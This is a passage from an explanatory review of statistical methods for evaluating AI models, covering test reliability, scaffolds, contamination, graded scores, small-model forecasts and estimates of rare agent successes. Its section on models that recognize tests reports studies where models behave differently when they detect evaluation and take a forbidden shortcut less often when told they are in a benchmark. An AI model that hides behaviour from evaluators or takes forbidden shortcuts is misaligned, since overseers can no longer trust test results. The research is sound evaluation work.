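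Repeated runs could therefore make the test with 20 hard tasks more reliable. If, as in the SWE-bench example, half of the chance variance comes from the choice of tasks and half from variation between runs, five runs per task would raise the reliability from 0.38 to 0.51. If all models also found the same tasks hard, the choice of tasks would not affect their ranking, and reliability could reach 0.86. A proxy that predicts future results better than one run of the test does might predict them worse than five runs do.

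Each rerun can take hours and returns only a pass or a failure. Wang concludes that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, evaluators will probably need to get more information from each question. This is the main statistical argument for graded scores, but those scores also vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit for work in business software, three runs of one model on the same task scored between 0.00 and 0.68.

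### Replacing a pass with its probability

On some tests, a single run can be as precise as the average of endless reruns. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first and gives the right option a probability of 0.7. A sampled answer would score 1 about seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. Miller recommends recording 0.7 instead, which removes all the variation between runs. In his example, where the chances of passing each question are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this cuts the total variance by two-thirds.

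The average of these probabilities is the closest AI counterpart of expected goals. It exactly equals the pass rate that endless reruns would produce, so ρ is 1 and the evaluator reduces noise without losing relevance. Expected goals lose some relevance because they leave out finishing skill.

The method does not work when a model reasons at length before answering or takes a series of actions. The probability of the final answer then depends on the preceding reasoning or actions, so an evaluator would have to average over many possible paths.

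Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is a poor substitute. At temperature 0 a model should always choose its most likely next word, so a true-or-false question with a 51 percent chance of a right answer would always score 1, and one with a 49 percent chance would always score 0. Miller shows that this can triple the variance from the choice of questions. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. With Bjarnason and colleagues' own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4 percent at temperature 0, and its scores still varied between runs.

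### Samples that are smaller than they look

Test items often come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the error bars about three times as wide. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions were only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. Bursts of shots in hockey also widen the error bars.

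A test may also have many items but few scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much this can matter.

| Model | Pass rate with nano-agent | Pass rate with R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 was far ahead of DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold, but the two models were practically tied with the other scaffold. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. Testing on more tasks would make all four pass rates more precise but would not settle which model is better in general.

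Hardy and colleagues express this problem in a formula for the reliability of a ranking of models:

reliability = M ÷ (M + I ÷ n + S ÷ s + E ÷ (n × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I is the variance from some models suiting particular items, S is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The test has n items and s scaffolds. With endless items, only M and S ÷ s would remain. If S were twice M and the test used two scaffolds, reliability could never exceed 0.5, however many items it had.

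On the nine main benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' study, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more when the goal is to rank general ability, raising reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

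The 0.95 figure for the invented 500-item test therefore applies to a fixed model and scaffold on similar items, and could be much lower for a broader claim. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks, across scaffolds and benchmarks, at 0.25. The 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very good.

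The wording of the prompt and the choice of AI judge add similar errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that these errors do not shrink as a test gains items. The usual error bars are therefore more misleading in larger tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical standard errors were 40 to 60 percent too small.

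Counting models can also overstate how much independent evidence a study has. The NHL's 32 teams are separate organizations with different players, whereas AI models often share training data, methods or even a base model. DeepSWE-preview, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-32B, another model in the same study. Hardy and colleagues count different reasoning-effort settings of one model as separate models, so fewer than 54 of their 54 models are independent. A proxy that works across several versions of one model may in effect have been tested only once. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated.

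Leaderboards create another problem because they compare many models at once. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to multiple comparisons. In a public comparison that *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

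### Contamination, saturation and new versions

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of 500 items but has memorized the answers to 50 of them, chosen at random. It will pass all 50 memorized items and 40 percent of the other 450, for a score of 46 percent. The extra six points are more than half of the 10-point spread between models in the earlier example.

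Reruns and split-half tests don't reveal that a model has memorized test items, because the model passes those items every time and they appear in both halves. Memorization would also inflate a graded score based on the probability of the right answer. Items written after the model's training ended give a better check.

A test is saturated when most models pass nearly everything. If the average pass rate on the 500 items rose from 50 to 95 percent and the spread between models shrank from 10 points to 1, reliability would fall from 0.95 to 0.51. The same items would no longer separate the models well. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise re-estimating reliability whenever the set of models changes.

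A hockey team's strength drifts during a season, while a saved copy of a model stays the same. But developers release new versions often, and each starts with no results of its own. peralice found that, in a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.1 took it in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. Results for an old version may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, especially if the scaffold or the benchmark has changed too.

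### Models that recognize tests

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, just as hockey players know which games count, and it may behave differently in the two settings. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked them which were tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest release did better than the company's older models in the study.

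The models answered direct questions about whether they were looking at a test, so these figures do not show how often the possibility would come up unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier using only that activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

A model can recognize a test without changing what it does. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of test awareness that influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

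In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

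In the other experiment, peralice added one line to the shortcut task, stating that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had a large effect on Fable 5.2 and little on Fable 5.1, doubling the gap between them from 23 to 46 points. This does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because a model could also infer the purpose of the test from the line. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

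When recognizing a test changes some models' scores more than others', as it did here, it distorts the scores and lowers the correlation between test results and behavior in real use. An equal change for every model would distort the scores but leave the ranking the same. The effect may recur in every run, so high reliability does not rule it out, and a graded score from the same runs may share it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes making tests more like ordinary use by building them from real conversations with identifying details removed.

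## Do graded scores predict a language model's later results better than counts of right answers?

When small language models fail most of a test, their graded scores have often predicted larger models' accuracy better than their counts of right answers have. On easier tests, the two measures often predict about equally well. The gap also tends to shrink as the small model gets closer in size to the large one.

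Developers need such forecasts because training a large model to test every idea would cost too much. To choose between two collections of training text, they may train a small model on each and compare the results. They may also train models of several sizes, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the size they want. The best-established scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next in ordinary text. Accuracy on particular tasks matters more to users but is harder to predict.

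### What accuracy discards

On many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator calculates the probability a model assigns to the text of each option. The model gets the item right if the correct option has the highest probability. The table shows one item with invented probabilities.

| Model | Right option | Three wrong options | Result | Right ÷ total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | Fail | 0.20 | −0.04 |
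| B | 0.09 | 0.10, 0.005, 0.005 | Fail | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | Pass | 0.30 | +0.01 |

A and B get the same accuracy score, although B assigns the right option more than four times as much probability as A does and nearly passes. If most small models fail an item, accuracy gives little information about which came closest.

The item also shows how a graded score can mislead. B gives the right option a higher probability than C does, but only C passes. This is because B puts nearly all the remaining probability on one wrong option, while C spreads it evenly over all of them. The last two columns take the wrong options into account. "Right ÷ total" is the right option's share of the total probability the model gives the four options. The margin is the right option's probability minus that of the most likely wrong option, so it is positive exactly when the model passes.

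Miller advises recording a probability instead of a sampled answer, which reduces the noise in a model's own score. But the studies below usually predict the accuracy of a different, larger model, and only a test can show which score predicts that best.

### Sharp jumps and wrong answers

Interest in graded scores grew out of a debate about sudden improvements in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict the ability.

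In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric and a shortage of test items can make a language model's abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, and the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow. The chance of a fully correct answer is that number to the tenth power, or about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.35. On a test with 100 items, the smallest model would usually score 0, the next about 3 and the largest about 35. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the score for single steps rises evenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that graded metrics smooth some of these jumps but not others.

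A smooth curve is easy to extend, but it helps a forecaster only if the smooth score is closely related to accuracy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined where this relation weakens. Using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how strongly models' scores on each question correlated with the computing power (compute) used to train them.

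On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between compute and the probability a model gave the right option was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Larger models usually give more probability to the right option, but they often give more to wrong options too, by widely varying amounts. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because each one matters only when a wrong option is nearly as probable as the right one.

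The Brier score, which is also graded, did no better than the divided probability, so allowing values between pass and fail does not by itself make a score predictable. The 2024 study showed which scores rise more smoothly with compute, but it did not test whether any of them forecast a larger model's accuracy.

### Choosing training data with small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training text. The models had from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The corpora included well-known collections of web text, mixtures of them, and versions without certain sources or low-quality pages.

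The better corpus in each pair was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, averaged over the three seeds. Decision accuracy is the percentage of the 300 pairs in which the small models' results favored the same corpus. A random ranking would score 50 percent on average, but with only 25 corpora it would score between 36 and 64 percent in 95 of 100 cases, so small departures from 50 mean little. Several corpora are also closely related, such as the five versions of Dolma 1.7, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

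Small models predicted the large models' results well even when scored by ordinary accuracy. Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent, using about 2 percent of the large models' compute. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same compute. The better ones predicted the large models' accuracy with an average error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to separate similar corpora.

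Magnusson and colleagues then replaced the small models' accuracy with graded scores, but kept the large models' accuracy as the target. On five of the ten tests, the probability of the right option predicted the better corpus more often than accuracy did when the models were small. On the other five, the two measures did almost equally well. With about 0.01 percent of the large models' compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model, graded scores predicted the better corpus more than 80 percent of the time on several tests. These included MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage.

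The gain was most useful on two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval. Models this small can hardly write a working program, so choosing the better corpus by their pass rates was right little more often than guessing. Choosing by the probability they gave to a correct program was right about 80 percent of the time. This is direct evidence that a graded score can predict later pass rates better than earlier pass rates do.

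On two math tests, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, decision accuracy stayed close to guessing with every score. One likely reason is that even the large models solved few of the problems, so chance determined much of their ranking and limited how well any score could predict it. Decision accuracy rose above 80 percent when Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, but the researchers did not settle whether this change is justified.

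The advantage also depended on the smaller models' size. Accuracy, the margin and the divided probability tended to predict better than the plain probability of the right option once the smaller models used at least a tenth of the large models' compute. Predictions from the plain probability sometimes even got worse. Shot attempts similarly lose their advantage over goals as a season goes on.

The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted later results about as well as the probability of the right one. The total is an odd measure of knowledge, because a model could raise it by favoring wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the training text covered the subject of the test. That may be enough to choose between ordinary corpora, but a developer who selected text to raise the total could end up with a model that is familiar with the subject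 and still picks wrong answers.

### Signal and noise

Some tests are much better than others for comparing small models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to identify them. They used 465 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and 30 benchmarks of knowledge, math and programming. Their definitions are

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, for models trained with similar compute

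noise = standard deviation of the scores of a model's last few checkpoints ÷ their average

Suppose 25 models score between 30 and 36 percent, with an average of 33. The signal is the range divided by the average, 6 ÷ 33, or 0.18. If each model's score typically varies by half a point between its last checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, the noise is 0.5 ÷ 33, or 0.015. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 12.

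Checkpoints are convenient because developers save them anyway. To test whether variation between checkpoints reflects other sources of randomness, Heineman and colleagues trained ten more models with different random starts and ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

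The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variation across benchmarks in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone explained much of it. Like reliability, the ratio does not measure relevance, which here means whether the lasting differences among small models resemble those among large ones.

**Changing the metric.** The first of three attempts to raise the ratio replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. For example, an answer of ten one-byte letters with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 ÷ 10, or 1 bit per byte. The table compares the two metrics when results from models with 150 million parameters are used to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

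| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
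| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 48% | 62% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90 percent of the benchmarks. But decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and the large models, so switching to bits per byte changes the target as well as the predictor. The last column therefore shows how well the small models' bits per byte predicts the large models' bits per byte, which is closer to a test of repeatability than of predictive validity.

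*DataDecide* used many of the same models and found that no small-model score predicted later math accuracy, although probabilities did predict later probabilities. The jump from 51 to 90 percent on Minerva MATH is probably another case of probabilities predicting probabilities. On the programming tests, *DataDecide* provides the missing evidence that graded scores also predict later passes.

A much higher signal-to-noise ratio does not always improve predictions, even with the easier target. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold, but decision accuracy fell slightly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 64.8, but decision accuracy reached only 62 percent, which could be due to chance with 25 corpora.

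Heineman and colleagues also ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio. Keeping the best 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, keeping six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. The large models are also scored on the shortened test, so the target appears to change here too. A developer who cares about all 57 subjects would still need to know whether scores on the 16 predict the score on the full test.

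Filtering may remove bad questions. Earlier work had found 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. We would expect about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence at best.

The third change was to average a model's scores over its last five checkpoints, which reduces noise without changing the metric. With 60-million-parameter models and the usual metrics, averaging only the small models' scores raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 62 to 69 percent. This is a real gain in predicting later results, because the target stayed the same. Averaging the large models' scores too, which makes the target less noisy, raised accuracy to 77 percent. With bits per byte, averaging both sets of scores raised accuracy only from about 69 to 71 percent. On single benchmarks, the effect was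 usually no more than a percentage point or two.

Averaging helped the usual metrics more because they were noisier. Comparing graded scores with an unaveraged count of right answers can therefore overstate the benefit of grading, as with repeated runs.

The best metric also changes as models improve. On a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH, the ratio for ordinary accuracy was 0.9 among models comparable to one with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.5 at the 7-billion level. On HellaSwag, it fell from 40 at the 1.5-billion level to 8 at the 32-billion level as the test became saturated.

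### How often forecasts from loss fail

Loss is also a graded score, calculated on general text instead of test questions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether accuracy improved predictably as loss fell. Accuracy improved predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much or showed no trend.

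The choice of general text also mattered. On CoQA, a reading test, which of two training corpora seemed to produce better results for a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. CommonsenseQA had an orderly curve in one research group's study but an irregular one in another's, and the second group used fewer answer choices.

The 39 percent is the share of tasks with orderly curves, not of correct forecasts, because Lourie and his co-authors classified existing results and did not predict those of new models. It also does not contradict the 80 percent in *DataDecide*, because a small model can show which of two corpora is better even if nobody can extend its accuracy curve to a larger size.

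Poorly trained small models may cause some of the failures. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) varied hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. They could not fit a reliable scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Only 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent for models with 134 million.

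*DataDecide* set its hyperparameters by rules of thumb, so better tuning might have improved its small-model rankings. The 2026 study forecasts loss rather than accuracy, so it cannot confirm this. It assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which earlier work supports only for models trained on the same data. Its authors expect that choosing between corpora will need different methods.

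### Open-ended tasks and larger models

Multiple-choice tests come with a short list of answers to score. A math problem or programming task has no such list, so researchers score the probability that a model gives to a complete worked solution.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted three formulas to the models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most. The first used compute, the second used the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and the third used the probability of a reference solution.

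All three predicted later passes about equally well. The graded score was slightly better when a model had few attempts at each problem and slightly worse when it had many. Its main advantage was that the fitted numbers in its formula barely changed, even when the researchers used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. The fitted numbers in the other two formulas settled down only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

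That stability is of limited use for forecasting because the formula converts the probability of a reference solution into a pass rate. To forecast a large model's pass rate before training it, a developer would first have to predict the probability it will assign to the reference solution. The study also predicted results for only one final model, and its findings may not hold for other model families.

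Reasoning written by a stronger model may be better text to score than reference solutions written for people. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that small models' scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, were noisy and trended in the wrong direction. Its method, rBridge, instead measures the probability that a small model assigns to reasoning written by a much stronger model.

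Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They run an expert solution through a model, so the model does not have to solve the problem itself. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they record measures such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top few and how evenly the model spread its probabilities. They average each of ten such measures with eight kinds of weights, which gives 80 graded scores.

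Their first test ranked 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition math and programming. They chose and weighted the scores using four benchmarks and a random 60 percent of the models, then predicted the ranking of all 18 on the two remaining benchmarks. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

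| Predictor | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single graded score | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

When Patel and colleagues chose three scores using all six benchmarks, the correlation was 0.88. It fell to 0.78 on benchmarks left out of the selection, which shows why this check is necessary with 80 candidate scores and only 18 models. Loss did poorly partly because the models came from different families and had different training data, and such models can have equal loss but unequal ability.

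The test's target was the real accuracy of the same models, not of later or larger ones. Patel and colleagues ran two further tests that did predict later or larger models' accuracy. In the first, they used graded scores from models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how the 25 *DataDecide* corpora would rank by the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on them. The graded scores matched the decision accuracy of direct testing with about 10,000 times less compute. In the second, they used graded scores to predict accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

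The corpus test is stronger evidence for graded scores than the ranking of the 18 models, because only the corpus test includes accuracy among the predictors. Patel and colleagues already had the models' pass rates on the other four benchmarks, which they used to choose their scores, and a model that does well on four hard reasoning tests will probably do well on a fifth. Ranking the models by their average pass rate on those four would show whether 80 graded scores add anything to a count of right answers.

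## Can estimated chances of success predict rare successes and failures in AI systems?

Estimated chances of success can reveal risks even when the observed count is zero, but they are often wrong, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Methods that multiply an agent's chances of completing each stage of a task have tended to underestimate its chance of completing the whole task, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the task is harmful.

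Suppose an agent fails a task in all ten of its test runs. If its true success rate is 1 percent, the chance of ten failures is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Ten failures are weak evidence for the lower rate. An evaluator would need 299 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 1 percent still matters if people can try many times, because the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is more than 99 percent.

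### Multiplying the stages

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low rates. The milestone method splits a task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent several times at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the stages' pass rates. Here is an invented programming task.

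| Stage | Runs | Passes | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Write a repair | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pass every check | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| **Whole task** | | | **0.006** |

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives an estimated chance of success of 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10, or about 1 in 167. If this estimate is right, 60 full runs would have about a 70 percent chance of producing no successes. Full runs also provide little information about the later stages, because only 6 percent reach the third. The xG+ measure in soccer similarly multiplies the chance of a shot by the chance that the shot would score.

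Twenty runs of each stage take roughly as long as 20 full runs, but the variance of the estimate is about nine times lower. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that splitting a task this way never increases the variance. The paper's formula omits some small terms, but the result holds with them included. In the example, the estimate's typical error is still about as large as the estimate itself.

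### When the product is wrong

Multiplying the stages' pass rates gives the right answer only if each stage's pass rate in the test matches its pass rate in real runs that reach it. Suppose the agent chooses a sound plan half the time and a hopeless one otherwise.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Hopeless plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
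| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.024 |

If the agent makes a new plan each time the evaluator starts a stage, the evaluator measures the averages and multiplies them to get 0.006. In a real run the agent keeps its plan, so the true rate is 0.024, four times as high.

Dependence between stages can also make the product too high. Phuong and colleagues started later stages from solutions written by people. If the agent's own work on the first stage is messier, its chance of passing the second might be 5 percent instead of 20, and the true rate would be 0.0015. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives limited supplies and limited time as two more cases where the way an agent completes one stage affects the next.

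The product is too low when the agent can reach the goal by a second route. If the agent in the example also has a 2 percent chance of finding a shortcut, its true success rate is about 2.6 percent, more than four times the estimate of 0.6 percent. A small chance of another route matters more when success along the expected route is rarer.

Passing the stages separately may also be easier than combining them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for this in math problems. A model gets eight attempts at each step and eight at the whole problem. If it never solves the whole problem, it tries again with a description of the steps, and then with their answers too. This helps separate failures to plan from failures to carry out the plan. However, a model counts as able to do a step if it succeeds just once in eight attempts. If it solved each of three steps at that rate,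 multiplying the rates would predict one success on the whole problem in 512 attempts, so eight failures would not be surprising.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs under fixed rules, is much better suited to multiplying success rates across steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before starting the full run. The correct move and the position it starts from are known at every step. The error rate also stayed stable as the number of disks grew, but few tasks that worry safety evaluators are this regular.

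### Expert best-of-N

If an agent never passes some stage, the milestone estimate is zero. For such stages, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N, in which a person helps the agent:

1. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions.
2. The evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gave to each.
3. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress, and the agent carries it out.
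4. If that action was number i on the list, the step gets a probability of 1 ÷ (i × (i + 1)).

Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would succeed alone. If the expert picked actions 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the estimate would be 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

The formula depends on an action's position on the list, not on how often the model would make progress without help. If all N actions would work, the chance of progress is close to 1, but the formula gives 1/2. The formula would give an agent that needed no help on 20 easy steps about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

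No conversion table can fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator could add trivial steps, such as printing a message, to an easy task until its score matched that of a hard one. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates.

### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, some adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 runs of every stage. They started each later stage from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage by the same agent. For best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step.

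They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every stage, in order, as the milestone method assumes. The other way checked only the final answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Stages | Full runs, strict | Milestone estimate | Full runs, final answer | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 8 | 96 | 95.2 | 96 | 0.4 |
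| Food sales | 2 | 73 | 76.9 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58 | 55.6 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46 | 39.2 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72 | 66.6 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38 | 31.7 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30 | 36.4 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27 | 24.8 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20 | 17.6 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Agent script | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
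| **Average** | | **46** | **44** | **58** | **3** |

The milestone estimates were close to the strict success rates, but they were below the final-answer rate on all ten tasks, by 14 points on average. On seven tasks, the final-answer rate was outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval. Two of those misses were by less than two points, which chance variation across 100 full runs could easily explain, but others were far too large for that.

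The gap comes from runs that reached the right answer without passing every stage. In the scavenger hunt, the agent had to solve a series of puzzles, each leading to the next file. Of the 100 runs, 46 passed every stage, but 79 ended with the right answer. One task had a stage with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous stage could still guess correctly. In another task, the model worked in marathons per hour, while the milestones were in kilometers per hour.

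Agent script was the only task with rare successes, and its strict rate of 1 percent comes from one successful run. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, and all seven did poor work. When the researchers changed the starting point of the second stage to a human-written solution, the milestone estimate rose more than fortyfold, from 0.1 to 4.3 percent.

Best-of-N estimates were far too low on every task and showed little relation to the true rates. For "double then double", which the agent almost always solved, the estimate was 0.4 percent. The formula gives this value if the expert accepts the first action at each of eight steps (0.5⁸). The researchers also had the expert count how many of ten possible actions would make progress, then used those fractions to estimate the chance of success. This raised the average estimate to about 41 percent, much closer to the truth.

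Højmark and colleagues concluded that both methods reduce variance but underestimate how often agents succeed. They had little evidence on rare successes, because the final-answer rate was at least 25 percent on nine of the ten tasks. The underestimate could be larger on harder tasks, where even an unlikely second route may account for most successes.

### Many attempts at the same task

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded from a record with no successes. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each attempted a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Both failed all ten unaided runs at every stage. From these results, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one full attempt would succeed.

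Forty failed full runs would rule out only success rates above about 9 percent at a similar level of confidence. The much smaller upper limit comes from assuming that the stages are independent. If they can depend on each other without limit, as when one lucky choice makes every stage succeed, 40 failed stage runs provide no more evidence than 40 failed full runs.

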